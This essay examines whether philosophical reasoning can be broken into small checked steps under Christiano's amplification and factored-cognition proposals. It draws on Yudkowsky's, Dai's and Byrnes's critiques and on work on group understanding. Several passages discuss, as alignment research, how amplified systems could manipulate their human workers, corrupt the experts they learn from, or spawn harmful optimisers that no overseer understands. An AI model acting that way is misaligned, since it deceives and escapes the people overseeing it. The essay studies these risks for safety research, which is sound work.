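# The objection that philosophical insight cannot be divided into separately checked steps

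## Amplification, and the objection stated in four premises

Amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that no person can answer or grade alone. A reasoner splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to many copies of itself or of an assistant, and assembles an answer from their results. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who worked on the idea from 2016 and for a time at OpenAI, proposed it as a way to build systems that surpass human judgement while still following it. The method assumes that hard thinking can be divided into small pieces that people can do and check separately. That assumption looks least believable in philosophy. According to the objection, an insight about knowledge or value comes to a single person who has the whole subject in view, and nobody can divide it into steps for strangers to check one at a time.

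Developers need such a method because they can train a machine learning system only where something or someone can score its output, as Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) observe in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A program can score a game of Go and a person can label a photograph, but nobody can quickly score an economic policy. Developers who substitute an easy measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, risk a system that earns high ratings by manipulating the users.

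### From one question to a tree

The procedure involves a human, H, and a model, X. Four steps go on at once, over and over:

1. H takes a question and writes a subquestion, which X answers. After several rounds of this, H answers the original question. The researchers keep the transcript.
2. They train a second model, H′, to predict the subquestions and final answers that H writes.
3. H′ takes the human's place and, with copies of X, answers many more questions.
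4. They train X to give directly the answers that H′ and the copies of X reached together. This last step is distillation.

At the start X answers at random, so H gets no help and can answer only the simplest questions. X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X's answers to work out slightly harder questions, X learns the new answers, and the range of questions widens. If all goes well, X ends up approximating an enormous team of copies of H while running as one fast model.

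Distillation does not preserve the team's structure, because X learns from questions and final answers. Christiano and colleagues note that X may come to treat a problem holistically, in a way quite unlike the human's decomposition. The objection about philosophy therefore applies to the team that produces the answers. X might consider an entire argument at once, but it would still have learned to imitate answers from workers who did not.

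Christiano calls the ideal form of the team HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018) describes a man named Hugh who can put questions to a machine that answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh thus consults a copy of himself, who consults further copies, without end. If every Hugh passes his question down unchanged, no answer comes back. One reader of the post pointed out that the process does finish if each Hugh answers the questions he can and divides only those he cannot. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) treats HCH as the limit that training would approach with unlimited data, model size and time.

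Another reader asked Christiano what a limited version could do with ten levels, ten questions per person and one day of work per person. A tree of that shape contains about 1.1 billion working days. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass along pointers to material as well as messages. He added that most people were less optimistic.

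Before any model is trained, there is the question of whether people can work like this at all. The hypothesis that they can is called factored cognition. *Factored Cognition*, the project page of Ought, a non-profit that ran experiments on the idea, starts with what a person can answer in 15 minutes with a computer. That person then gets 100 assistants, who are equally able and also limited to 15 minutes, and each assistant gets 100 more. Each of them is a bounded worker, meaning a person or model that sees only a small context, works briefly and keeps no memory afterwards.

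### Why the workers are short-lived

One reason is that examples of long deliberation are slow to produce. A model learns to imitate a worker from records of that worker's decisions, and recording a month of thought takes someone a month. Ought knows of only one concrete way to turn deliberation into training data, which is to record people taking explicit actions in narrow contexts.

Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with ordinary training on five toy problems. In one, the model had to say where an item ends up after the same shuffle, σ, is applied to 64 items up to 63 times. Shuffling 2k times can be decomposed into shuffling k times and then k times more, or σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)). Ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while amplification consulted the decomposing expert between 6,000 and 24,000 times, depending on the problem. However, that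 expert was a hand-written program, and the researchers say their experiments provide no evidence about whether humans can decompose interesting real tasks.

The shuffling problem also illustrates a local check, a test of one step that needs only that step and its immediate inputs. Someone who learns that eight shuffles take item x to place y, and that eight more take y to z, can confirm that sixteen take x to z without knowing anything else about the problem. Ought's *Factored Cognition Primer* (2022) contrasts this kind of supervision, over reasoning steps, with supervision of final results alone.

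The other reason is safety. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano worries that some message, perhaps a clever argument, could turn a cooperative worker into a saboteur. Adding ten copies of the worker would not help, since the same message would turn all ten. He proposes showing workers only questions too simple to carry an attack. Ten people each writing a test question every 30 seconds would produce about two million a year, and he thinks a team that also searched deliberately for dangerous questions could test the equivalent of 100 million. He feels fairly safe with 10⁸ possible questions, fairly unsafe with 10³⁰, and unsure in between. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders estimates that this range corresponds to roughly 10 to 38 words of typical English text.

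Saunders adds that if a worker can only ever see a finite stock of short messages, someone could write down the worker's response to each one and replace the worker with the resulting table. Anyone who doubts that a vast assembly of lookup tables could do philosophy should doubt this version of the scheme too. It is much easier to imagine a worker contributing to a philosophical argument if they have a whole day and can read whatever they have time for, but such a worker is also easier to corrupt. Cost and safety are both reasons to make tasks smaller, although doing so strengthens the philosophical objection.

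As far as is publicly known, laboratories in 2026 use methods related to this scheme rather than the scheme itself. Distillation takes few resources and works well. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* describes how developers can reproduce most or all of a model's performance by training another to imitate its outputs. To help humans with grading, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists AI critics, debate between models and Constitutional AI (training against a written set of principles), with results it calls promising but mixed. Labour is also being divided on a large scale. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI sometimes trains models alongside other agents, with tools for messaging each other, and that 10,000 agents together solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days. Those agents organise themselves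 to suit the task, whereas the scheme uses a tree of workers who cannot see the whole. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), it "remains open" which tasks can be usefully decomposed.

### A tree for one philosophical question

According to one analysis, knowledge is justified true belief, so a person knows something when they believe it, have good reason to believe it, and are right. Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963, and a tree of bounded workers could also reach his conclusion. The worker at the top reasons that one counterexample would settle the matter, and asks another worker for a story in which somebody has a justified true belief but lacks knowledge. Suppose the second worker returns a familiar one. A woman looks at the station clock, which has always kept good time, sees that it reads three, and believes it is three. She is right, but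 she doesn't know that the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The top worker then sends out three questions about the story.

| Subquestion | How a worker settles it |
|---|---|
| Is her belief true? | By comparing two lines of the story: she believes it is three, and it is three |
| Is her belief justified? | By noting that the clock had a good record and that she saw no sign of a fault |
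| Does she know that it is three? | By considering the case and judging |

If the answers are yes, yes and no, the top worker concludes that justified true belief is not enough for knowledge. That inference is elementary logic that anyone can check locally.

The question whether she knows is harder to deal with. A worker who wanted to divide it would need a list of what knowledge requires, and the top question was what belongs on that list. With justified true belief as the list, the worker returns "yes" and the counterexample vanishes. With some richer list, the worker has assumed an answer to the very thing in dispute. So the worker has to take the case whole and say what seems right. (Whether her belief is justified is arguably a judgement of the same sort, though there the worker can at least point to reasons.)

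An undivided leaf is no trouble for amplification, since every tree has to end in judgements that somebody makes without further help. The story runs to about forty words, slightly over the top of Saunders's range, and a worker with 15 minutes can judge it easily. The difficulty is how to treat errors in these judgements. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) contrasts debate protocols that treat human judgements as correct by definition with a setting in which the human may carry out a check wrongly, so any guarantee depends on the error rate. If the worker's "no" defines the right answer about the woman and the clock, a philosopher who disagrees has nothing to appeal to. Otherwise, someone has to estimate the error rate for a kind of question that has no answer key.

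The tree also makes the work look easier than it was, because whoever drew it already knew the result. The single node "Find a counterexample" contains most of what was original in Gettier's paper.

### Four premises and three conclusions

The objection tends to arrive as one thought. It contains four claims, and a person could accept any of them and reject the others.

- The one-mind premise: philosophical insight requires unified understanding, a grasp of how all the parts of a subject bear on one another, held by a single thinker.
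- The tacit-knowledge premise: philosophical judgement depends on knowledge that guides its holder but that the holder cannot fully put into words, so workers cannot pass it on in short messages.
- The reframing premise: philosophers often make progress by replacing the question or the concepts they began with, and no subtask of the original question contains that move.
- The checking premise: a philosophical argument can pass a local check at every step and still fail, because its soundness depends on matters that no single step displays.

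Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, raised something close to the one-mind premise when he asked how workers who live for a day could jointly invent a piece of mathematics that none of them understands. The tacit-knowledge premise comes mainly from the researcher Wei Dai. Saunders reports Dai's view that people bring implicit knowledge to a task when they see all of it, and that some of this knowledge is lost when the task is divided. Christiano partly agrees. He writes that some human abilities cannot be broken into pieces, but he proposes to keep dividing tasks and accept the loss.

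The clock story barely tests the one-mind premise, because one worker can see all of it. It does illustrate tacit knowledge, because most people who deny that the woman knows the time would struggle to state the rule they are applying. Someone might reframe the problem by asking what purpose the word "knowledge" serves instead of looking for the ingredients of knowledge, but nobody in the tree has the job of suggesting this. Every row of the table can also pass its check while the argument depends on an unstated assumption, that verdicts about odd cases should overturn a general theory.

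People who accept some of these premises conclude that bounded workers cannot produce philosophical insight, cannot verify it, or cannot keep the whole system safe. These three conclusions often appear together, but they need different support.

In mathematics, a proof that took years to find may take days to check. If philosophy were similar, amplification would still be useful even if the premises about one mind, tacit knowledge and reframing were all true. Only the premise about checking rules out having one undivided thinker supply the ideas and a tree of workers test them.

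Hubinger assesses safety separately from performance. If trees of humans cannot replicate "intuitive flashes of insight", and hard tasks need such flashes, the trained system will be less competitive, but this does not settle whether its aims are acceptable. A system that is poor at philosophy may be harmless, and capable, well-meaning workers can together form a dangerous system. In Christiano's example, a group asks what the user wants, receives a description of the user's values, and then asks which behaviour is best according to that description. Both requests look innocent, but together they produce a system that optimises for a description which may be wrong. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* makes the related complaint that a worker cannot tell whether a task is benign without its full context, while giving every worker the full context defeats the point of the scheme. That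 complaint would apply even if bounded workers were excellent philosophers.

Failing at philosophy makes the system unsafe only if it has to settle philosophical questions to behave well. Saunders thinks something like this condition holds for the version with very short messages. Its designers would first need to understand metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress, well enough to write it as an explicit procedure for workers who are little more than lookup tables.

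### Philosophy as an obstruction

Christiano's definition of an obstruction makes the objection more exact. A policy is any rule that maps inputs to outputs. The amplification of a policy A, written A⁺, is whatever a process can achieve within a fixed time limit by running A any number of times. An obstruction is a partition of the available policies into a weaker set L and a stronger set U such that no member of L can be amplified to match any member of U. In symbols, A⁺ ⪰ C never holds when A is in L and C is in U, where ⪰ means that people would be at least as happy with the policy on the left as with the one on the right.

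Repeating amplification and distillation does not overcome an obstruction. Suppose training starts with a policy in L. The amplified team does not match anything in U, and distillation yields a policy no better than the team it imitates, so the new policy is also in L. The same reasoning applies to every later round.

Christiano can prove that an obstruction exists in one artificial case. Suppose a person's brain encodes a random function. The person hears a string of zeros and ones, one digit per second, and then reports the function's value for that string, which can't be learned any other way. If the amplification procedure lasts N seconds, it can never obtain the value for a string of N + 1 digits, however many copies of the person take part. This loss is harmless if the values are noise, but serious if they carry information about how to act effectively. The philosophical counterpart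 would be a judgement that someone reaches only after ten years with a subject, and that nobody can reconstruct from any number of shorter periods of study.

The objection is then that philosophy is an obstruction. If U contains the policies that handle philosophical questions as well as a good philosopher could with years of undivided thought, and L contains the rest, the claim is that amplifying a policy in L never produces one in U.

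This claim is hard to establish. Slow or wasteful progress does not count as an obstruction, because Christiano and colleagues require only that delegation help at all. If ten copies of a model together do 10 per cent better than one, that improvement is still enough to train on. To refute the claim, a defender of amplification needs only one policy below the line whose amplification is above it. The claim also depends on the time limit and the size of the messages, so philosophy could be an obstruction for workers who see twenty words but not for workers who have a day.

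Christiano treats the general question as unsettled. In *Towards formalizing universality* he asks whether large enough teams of humans can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some reasoning works but is beyond human understanding. Elsewhere he suggests that a favourable answer might involve a small core of simple questions whose answers, combined often enough, yield reasoning of any sophistication. He doubts that this core would itself say which decision theory is right, for example. *Universality and security amplification* compares it to a solution to metaphilosophy that automates the way humans answer such questions. No such core exists if philosophical insight cannot be built up from the answers to simple questions.

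## Whether the understanding must sit in one mind

One reason to doubt that such a core exists is that somebody may have to understand an idea before anyone can invent or explain it. A worker who sees only a small part of a subject may never understand it. Christiano raised this difficulty against his own proposal in *Capability amplification* (2016). He imagines a person who lasts for one day and has never encountered calculus, and asks how copies of this person could write a very good textbook on general relativity. The most natural plans require at least one copy to understand the theory, and there may be no way to teach it to such a person in a day. The understanding would then have to be spread across many copies, who would still have to write sentences that explain the theory correctly. Christiano says that this sounds hard. He also thinks that concepts slightly too complicated for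 any one worker are the most interesting obstacle to study in groups of people, since the usual approaches to collaboration mostly do not address them.

### An invention with no everyday metaphor

Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) presents a sharper version of the case. His agents also live for one day. They start out knowing arithmetic and can understand algebra by the evening. He asks how a system of such agents could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks.

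To train a network, a computer adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that a measure of error goes down. The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, and it gives the slope of the error in each direction. A better step also takes into account how the slope itself changes. That information is in the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with one row and one column for every parameter. For a network with a million parameters the table has 10¹² entries, or about four terabytes at four bytes each. The method never forms this table. It needs only the product of the Hessian H with particular directions v, which it can estimate from two gradients:

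Hv ≈ [g(θ + εv) − g(θ)] / ε

Here θ is the current parameters, g is the gradient and ε is a small number. Conjugate gradient, a standard procedure, uses a series of these products to find a good step, and the computer stores only a few lists of a million numbers.

An example with two parameters shows this. If the error is x² + xy + 2y², the gradient is (2x + y, x + 4y), which is (3, 5) at (1, 1). With ε = 0.01, a step in the direction (1, 2) leads to (1.01, 1.02), where the gradient is (3.04, 5.09). Subtracting the first gradient from the second and dividing by 0.01 gives (4, 9), which is also what multiplying (1, 2) by the full table gives.

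Someone who knows only arithmetic can do that subtraction, so a crowd of bounded workers could easily carry out the method. Yudkowsky is asking whether they could invent it. He chose the example, which he admits was already a little out of date, because it has no everyday metaphor. People can think of a second derivative as acceleration, but he knows of no comparison that would explain Hessian-free optimisation to someone without a mathematical grasp of calculus well enough for them to use it in an engineering design. Even if one existed, someone ignorant of calculus would be very unlikely to think of it.

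He also rules out a trivial solution, in which the agents simply operate a Turing machine (an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols by fixed rules) running somebody else's AI program. In that case they would contribute no more than an immortal dog trained to work the machine.

This is an argument about capability, and Yudkowsky supports it with an example from Go. Suppose a network chooses somewhat better moves when it runs for longer. An engineer trains a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 steps, runs the second network on from there, and repeats the process. The result can never play better than the original network would if it ran forever, and that may not be very well. AlphaGo, the program Christiano offered as a model for amplification, avoids this problem because the rules of Go determine who has won, however the network evaluates the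 position. Amplified humans have only the opinions they converge on. The problem applies to philosophy more than to most subjects, because philosophy has no equivalent rules for determining which answer is right.

Christiano accepts that amplification works no better than letting a human think for arbitrarily long, but he expects that people, even those who each have only a short time, will eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions we face. Yudkowsky is not sure that a system of people with an IQ of 90 who live for one day would ever get as far as fire or the wheel, but he is much more hopeful about a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano. The disagreement is therefore partly about each worker's lifespan and intelligence.

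The answer also depends on what counts as good enough. According to Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, the project does not aim to build assistants that make centuries' worth of philosophical progress. Zhu's standard is a team of 1,000 competent people working for ten years, who could make substantial progress on metaphilosophy. Matching those 10,000 years of ordinary competent labour would still be demanding, but a critic cannot refute the scheme just by naming a work of genius that it would fail to produce.

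In the discussion below Yudkowsky's post, Christiano added that people can distribute anything they can formalise. One worker can be responsible for constraint A and another for constraint B, while a third reasons about "the theory that satisfies both A and B" without spelling out either. On his view, intuition lets a mathematician quickly reach conclusions that they would reach more slowly through formal steps, and amplification does not need to be fast.

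This answer works well for Hessian-free optimisation. The definition of a derivative fits on a page, and a worker can check each line of a derivation without knowing what it is for. Finding a useful derivation among all the valid ones is harder, though a large enough search could do it in principle. The answer helps much less in philosophy, where there is often nothing formal to distribute. The workers judging the stopped-clock story, for example, had no agreed definition of knowledge.

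### Good workers in a system that nobody understands

Yudkowsky's second argument is that even if the workers succeed, their good intentions would give no assurance about the system they form. When he pressed Christiano to describe the working system, Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass round one another's phone numbers, none of whom has any idea of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

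The philosopher John Searle published the Chinese room thought experiment in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and the man matches the characters by shape and copies out the ones the rules prescribe. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Many critics replied that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and still not know what he was saying.

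Yudkowsky agrees with the critics that the room can understand Chinese although the man inside does not. He uses the example to argue that a whole can lack properties that its parts have, including good intentions, just as it can have properties that they lack. A man who cannot read the menu cannot make the room's restaurant order reflect his own taste in food. Similarly, Yudkowsky argues, an agent's alignment (roughly, its trying to do what its operators want) applies to things that the agent understands. The workers who carry out steps of Hessian-free optimisation cannot tell whether the system is using it for good or evil, so they would not know when to break the rules even if they had permission.

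The capability argument and the alignment argument together form a dilemma. Workers who understand everything they are doing will not get very far, and a group that gets further does so by running something its members do not understand. Anyone who answers the first problem by pointing out that patient clerks can run any program has accepted the second.

Christiano replies that his case never rested on the idea that aligned parts make an aligned whole. Systems do not turn against their operators by magic, he says. They do so when some process inside them optimises for the wrong thing. His plan is to build weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in a way that adds capability without introducing one, and repeat. When a commenter protested that such pressures exist even among ordinary people, Christiano answered that he had been stating a goal. He listed three pressures that worried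 him:

- The workers may deliberately optimise for something, in order to keep up with competitors, that they are unable to align.
- Some ideas may spread through the group because they are good at spreading.
- A worker may occasionally start to pursue harmful ends, at random or in response to a particular situation.

Christiano also concedes that aligned workers can start a harmful optimiser. Yudkowsky's example is a group so large that it amounts to a clever search for whatever wins the workers' approval. The workers have an IQ of 90 and a single day to think, so the search would probably find ways to manipulate them. Christiano agrees that this would put everyone "back to square one". In *Universality and security amplification* he adds that, besides being sensible, the workers need to know which kinds of optimisation cause trouble and avoid starting them. He thinks a sufficiently paranoid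 person might manage this now, but he mainly hopes that researchers will come to understand the problem better.

Yudkowsky's argument shows that we can't infer that a system is good from the fact that its workers are good. Christiano's plan therefore needs some other reason to trust the system, which the argument leaves open. A tax auditor can find fraud in a chemical company without knowing any chemistry, because missing receipts look much the same in every industry. If dangerous optimisation also has recognisable signs, workers could look for them without understanding the subject matter. For instance, workers who don't know what the user's values are might still notice that it is risky to optimise for a description of them. Nobody has yet supplied a reliable list of such signs, and they might be particularly hard to find in philosophy, where a surprising conclusion about value can result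 from good reasoning as well as from manipulation.

Christiano thinks the underlying disagreement is about whether cognitive work can be decomposed. He suggested finding simple, concrete tasks on which his intuitions and Yudkowsky's differ, and testing them. Inventing Hessian-free optimisation was not a suitable task because machine learning systems in 2018 were nowhere near developing new algorithms. Ought and others later tested divided reasoning on smaller tasks.

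### Whether anyone above a threshold can reason about anything

Christiano's confidence that short-lived workers will converge on good answers draws on the idea of a universality threshold. A reasoner above the threshold can reach any level of understanding given enough time, because every difficult insight comes from a chain of smaller, easier ones, while a reasoner below it gets stuck at some level however long it thinks. According to Zhu, Christiano thinks that chimpanzees are below the threshold and that most humans past some level of intelligence are above it.

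Zhu illustrates the idea by asking whether a person with an IQ of 120 who knows only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years. Start with somebody who has an IQ of 180 and suppose that 2,000 years would be enough, which seems feasible given that people below that level have made most of the progress in mathematics. Then suppose that a person with an IQ of 160 needs 100 years for what the first person does in one year, and apply the same rate from 160 to 140 and from 140 to 120. The person with an IQ of 120 needs

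2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2,000,000,000 years.

Zhu's point is that people have poor intuitions about what two billion years of reflection could achieve.

The arithmetic is right, but each step assumes that a weaker thinker can reproduce a stronger one's progress at some finite rate, which a critic denies. Even Christiano thinks that the rate from chimpanzee to human is not finite. The ladder therefore shows only what follows if people are above the threshold where such a rate exists, and other evidence is needed to show that they are. The history of mathematics provides some, but it comes from people who studied for decades and taught one another in person.

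The person on the ladder also remembers everything. Splitting two billion years into single days would take about 730 billion workers, more than 600 times as many as in the ten-level tree that Christiano was asked about, and each would have to learn what mattered from earlier workers and leave something useful for later ones. Zhu doubts that a plain tree of questions and answers could accumulate knowledge in this way. Zhu suggests that if someone who did not know calculus had to work out how to build a rocket, the tree would need a shared memory that every worker could read and write. The workers would then serve the larger system "much like ants in an ant colony", though Zhu is unsure how the details would go.

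The word "universal" is ambiguous as well. Zhu defines a universal reasoner as one that can carry out the steps of any Turing machine through reflection. A careful clerk with enough paper meets that definition, and so does the man in Searle's room. Universality in this sense means that the group could compute anything a computer can, which Yudkowsky never disputed. But according to the one-mind premise, the workers could not reach the result by steps whose point they understand.

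Christiano's later *Towards formalizing universality* comes closer to this. It defines "ascription universality", which a question-answering system has, roughly, when it is better informed than any particular simpler computation. Suppose a team of clerks runs a chess program by hand, and the program plays a move because it leads to mate in nine. If the team can say only that the rules prescribed the move, the program is better informed than the team. A universal team could report the mate. Christiano believes that the alignment of amplified systems largely depends on whether HCH, his idealised tree of humans, has this property. No one has shown that it does. Zhu's list of open problems includes whether people can safely decompose every task that matters without building an AI out of "human transistors".

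### The colleague who leaves the meeting

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, explains what a single mind might contribute that a tree would lose. He describes understanding as a vast number of small routines running in parallel. Most are inactive most of the time, but each monitors for situations where it is relevant. A programmer can rely on the false rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and on a Mac because other routines detect the exceptions. One responds to file paths, another to code that draws windows and buttons, and another to calls to the operating system.

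Byrnes contrasts factored cognition with a team meeting. In the meeting, someone sits silently most of the time and speaks up when a colleague suggests an idea that this person tried last week without success. In factored cognition, he says, the same person presents a report and leaves, so anything important they would have said later is lost. He is "cautiously pessimistic" about the approach for this reason.

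A philosophical tree could fail in the same way. Suppose a worker in one branch concludes that people are never to blame for what they could not have avoided. Much later, a worker in another branch proposes that a driver who falls asleep at the wheel is to blame for the crash. If the two could talk, the first would object, or would realise that the principle needs a qualification about the decision to drive while tired. But the first worker has gone, and nobody in the second branch knows the principle exists.

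A commenter on Yudkowsky's post similarly argued that the branches of a game-playing program's search need links to each other as well as to the top, because what the program learns from one line of play can help it judge another. Christiano replied that a tree can imitate such a link. A worker who wants the result from another branch can ask for that whole branch again as a subquestion, which is wasteful but works if the worker knows which branch to ask for. But Byrnes's colleague is valuable because the speaker did not know that last week's failure was relevant.

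The system could look for such conflicts routinely. If the workers have reached 1,000 conclusions, there are 499,500 pairs to compare, and a tree with a billion workers could easily assign one to each pair. Three claims can conflict even when each pair of them is compatible, so the workers should also compare triples, of which there are about 166 million. There are about 41 billion sets of four, which is too many to give each its own worker. The workers could make fewer comparisons by sorting conclusions by topic, but the most interesting conflicts may well be between conclusions sorted under different topics. A person who knows the subject well is not reliable at this either, but notices many of the important conflicts with almost no effort, which might be a very large advantage in efficiency.

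How much understanding the workers lose depends on how long each of them has. In another exchange in the same discussion, Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists, taking turns of a week each, could complete a project that would take one competent scientist a year. The commenter thought that they probably could, because a newcomer might spend a day or two learning what the others had found and use the rest of the week to add to it. But the commenter did not believe that ten million scientists with ten minutes each, or about 190 years in total, could replace even one scientist with a week. None of them would have time to catch up, so the knowledge would have to exist in the pattern of messages between them. Someone else doubted that even a week each would be enough, because a scientist might spend all of it absorbing the earlier work and then vanish.

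On this account, a worker needs more time than it takes to catch up. Catching up is quick in a subject with good summaries. Philosophy has textbooks and encyclopaedias, but philosophers often disagree about what a summary should say, and a newcomer who relies on one may adopt the mistake that the group needs to find.

### Understanding that a group can have

Some philosophers treat belonging to an individual as part of what "understanding" means. In *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), Jonathan Kvanvig distinguishes knowing many separate facts from understanding a subject, which requires a person to grasp how the facts explain and support one another. A student might memorise every sentence of a textbook on relativity, and know on the author's authority that each is true, without understanding relativity. If grasping happens only in a single consciousness, workers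 who each know one sentence do not understand it either, and the premise that understanding must sit in one mind is true by definition.

Other accounts treat grasping as a set of abilities. Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), says that a person who understands why something is so can follow an explanation of it, give one in their own words, and work out what would follow in a similar case. Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks (2005) hold that scientists find a theory intelligible when they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Groups can have abilities of the kind Hills describes. A well-organised tree of workers might explain Hessian-free optimisation to a visitor and adapt it to a new problem. It would have more trouble meeting de Regt and Dieks's standard, because when no worker can simply see a consequence, the workers calculate it step by step.

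Kenneth Boyd's *Group Understanding* (2021) distinguishes two views. On the deflationary view, a group understands something when most or all of its members do. On the inflationary view, the group's understanding does not depend only on its members' understanding. The textbook of relativity by one-day workers is impossible on the first view and conceivable on the second. Deciding which view uses the word "understanding" better would not show whether the workers could write the book, so evidence about actual groups is more useful here.

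In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described a navigation team he had observed on a US Navy ship. Crew members on deck measured the directions of landmarks, and others recorded the figures and plotted the ship's position. When the gyrocompass failed on the way into harbour, the team had to correct every measurement by hand. Over the next few dozen calculations, it settled into an efficient division of the arithmetic that nobody had planned. Hutchins concluded that the team had found the solution before any of its members had.

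Here a group did invent a procedure that no individual had in mind, which counts against the strongest form of the one-mind premise. But the case is small, because the procedure was just a better order for adding a few numbers, and everyone involved knew that the aim was to find the ship's position. The sailors also worked side by side, overheard each other and remembered their earlier attempts, so their situation was like one in which Byrnes's colleague stays in the room.

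Reliance on other people's results is far more common in research than this sort of collective invention. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discusses a physics paper with 99 authors that reported the lifetime of a type of subatomic particle. No single person could have done the experiment, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a particular number. Hardwig sees two ways to describe the outcome. Either a physicist can know the result without having all the evidence for it, or only the community knows it. He notes that the second description preserves the traditional idea that knowing something requires possessing the evidence, at the price of a knower who is not a person. (Whether philosophers can rely on one another's conclusions to the same extent is disputed.)

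Hardwig's example of the physicists shows that a group can establish a result even though no member has all the evidence, but it does not show that a group can do without understanding. Each physicist had years of training, understood a substantial part of the experiment and knew what the measurement was for. A team member who heard an absurd figure could recognise the error, whereas workers with fifteen minutes and no background might pass it on.

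The one-mind premise is therefore false if it means that one person must hold all the parts of a subject before a group can discover or establish anything about it. A weaker version is much harder to reject. It holds that the parts of an inquiry must be able to affect one another, including when nobody expected them to, and that something must last long enough to make this happen. One mind does this well, and a lasting team with a shared memory can do some of it. Short-lived workers who see only their own question and its immediate answers have no obvious way to do it. Designers could answer this objection by giving workers larger contexts or longer lives, but either change would require more training data and weaken security, which is why Christiano kept both small.

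Another part of the premise still holds where safety is concerned. Even if nobody follows every step, some worker or overseer needs to understand enough of the work as a whole to recognise when it has begun to serve the wrong goal.

People who ask philosophical questions, such as what knowledge is or what makes a life go well, usually want to understand the answer. Most philosophers would be dissatisfied if a system gave them a correct analysis of knowledge with a billion checked steps that no person could survey. They would have the answer without understanding it, like a student who has memorised a textbook. An AI developer who only needs a system to act on the right answer could accept that result. A person who wanted to understand the answer would still need an explanation short enough to grasp. The system might be able to write one, but the person would have to understand it for themselves.

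## Tacit knowledge that short messages leave out

An explanation can contain only what its author can put into words, and people often know more than that. Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who turned to philosophy, made this the theme of *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). For example, most people can recognise a friend's face in a crowd, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. Polanyi called such knowledge tacit and thought all other knowledge depends on it. Even someone following a written rule needs an unwritten sense of when the rule applies.

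Bounded workers cannot pass on such knowledge, and how much they lose as a result depends partly on why nobody has written it down. Sometimes nobody has looked closely enough. When the Japanese company Matsushita began to develop a home bread machine in 1985, its engineers could not reproduce the way a master baker kneads dough. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer on the team, apprenticed herself to a hotel baker in Osaka and eventually noticed that the baker twisted the dough while stretching it. Once she could describe the movement, her colleagues could build it into a machine. But she could describe it only after a period of imitation and practice, which a worker who works for only 15 minutes does not get. In other cases, people have studied the knowledge closely and still written down only part of it, as generations of grammarians have done with native speakers' sense of what sounds right.

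### What a translator cannot hand over

Wei Dai's main example is translation, which Christiano restates in *Universality and security amplification*. A translator has seen many English phrases with their French translations and has learned to predict the French from the English. The translator can use this ability by reading a sentence but can't break it into parts to distribute. Dai's explanation is that the knowledge is stored in the connections of a large neural network, the brain, which responds properly only to the kind of input it learned from. For a translator, that means whole sentences in context, so three words in isolation leave most of the knowledge unused.

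*The Shallowness of Google Translate* (ArtsJournal, 2018) describes an experiment in which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave Google's translation program a remark about a couple who own two of everything, including "his car and her car". French possessives agree with the thing owned, not the owner, so the program produced *sa voiture et sa voiture*, which translates each half correctly but loses the contrast. Someone comparing either half with the English would approve it, while someone who had read the whole remark would see that the contrast was the point and add *à lui* and *à elle* to preserve it. Language models now translate far better than that program did, by processing the passage as a whole. A tree whose workers each saw one phrase would be likely to make the same mistake.

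Christiano accepts that dividing the task makes the translation worse. After enough rounds, he says, the system may know no French and only be able to recommend consulting a dictionary. He calls the result an "impoverished overseer", which can respond to only the billion or so most common queries. He thinks this could be acceptable if the system learns to make good use of outside sources, including human experts. Dai doubts that the system could learn from experts safely. In long exchanges, it may corrupt the experts and then learn from the corrupted versions, while in short exchanges it would again miss their tacit knowledge.

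Dai also asked for a worked example and, in 2018, proposed a 20-word sentence with a subtle ambiguity. It says that "some of the undisciplined children in his class" were unable to keep still for longer than a few seconds. Christiano's workers would cut the sentence in two at every possible place, ask what each half might mean, and then ask what each pair of meanings could mean together. They would treat each half in the same way. If they share no results, the number of phrases they must interpret in a sentence of n words is

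T(n) = 1 + 2[T(1) + T(2) + … + T(n − 1)] = 3ⁿ⁻¹.

The tree for Dai's sentence has about 1.16 billion nodes, although the sentence contains only 210 different phrases. Amplification allows for enormous trees, so this size is not an objection. Dai was worried about the knowledge that workers need to combine the pieces. They need an explicit theory of how meaning works, and linguists do not have a complete one. At the time, a machine learning system could learn to translate but could not learn to do linguistics, so the tree required a harder skill to accomplish an easier one.

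Errors would also be hard to repair. A programmer fixing a translation program can look at an intermediate result and sense that it is wrong, but workers who have lost their feel for the language cannot. Christiano would add each failure to a record of experience that later decisions could draw on, without expecting the system to trace each error to its origin. He conceded that the system might sometimes have to rely on a rule that works well for reasons no one can detect.

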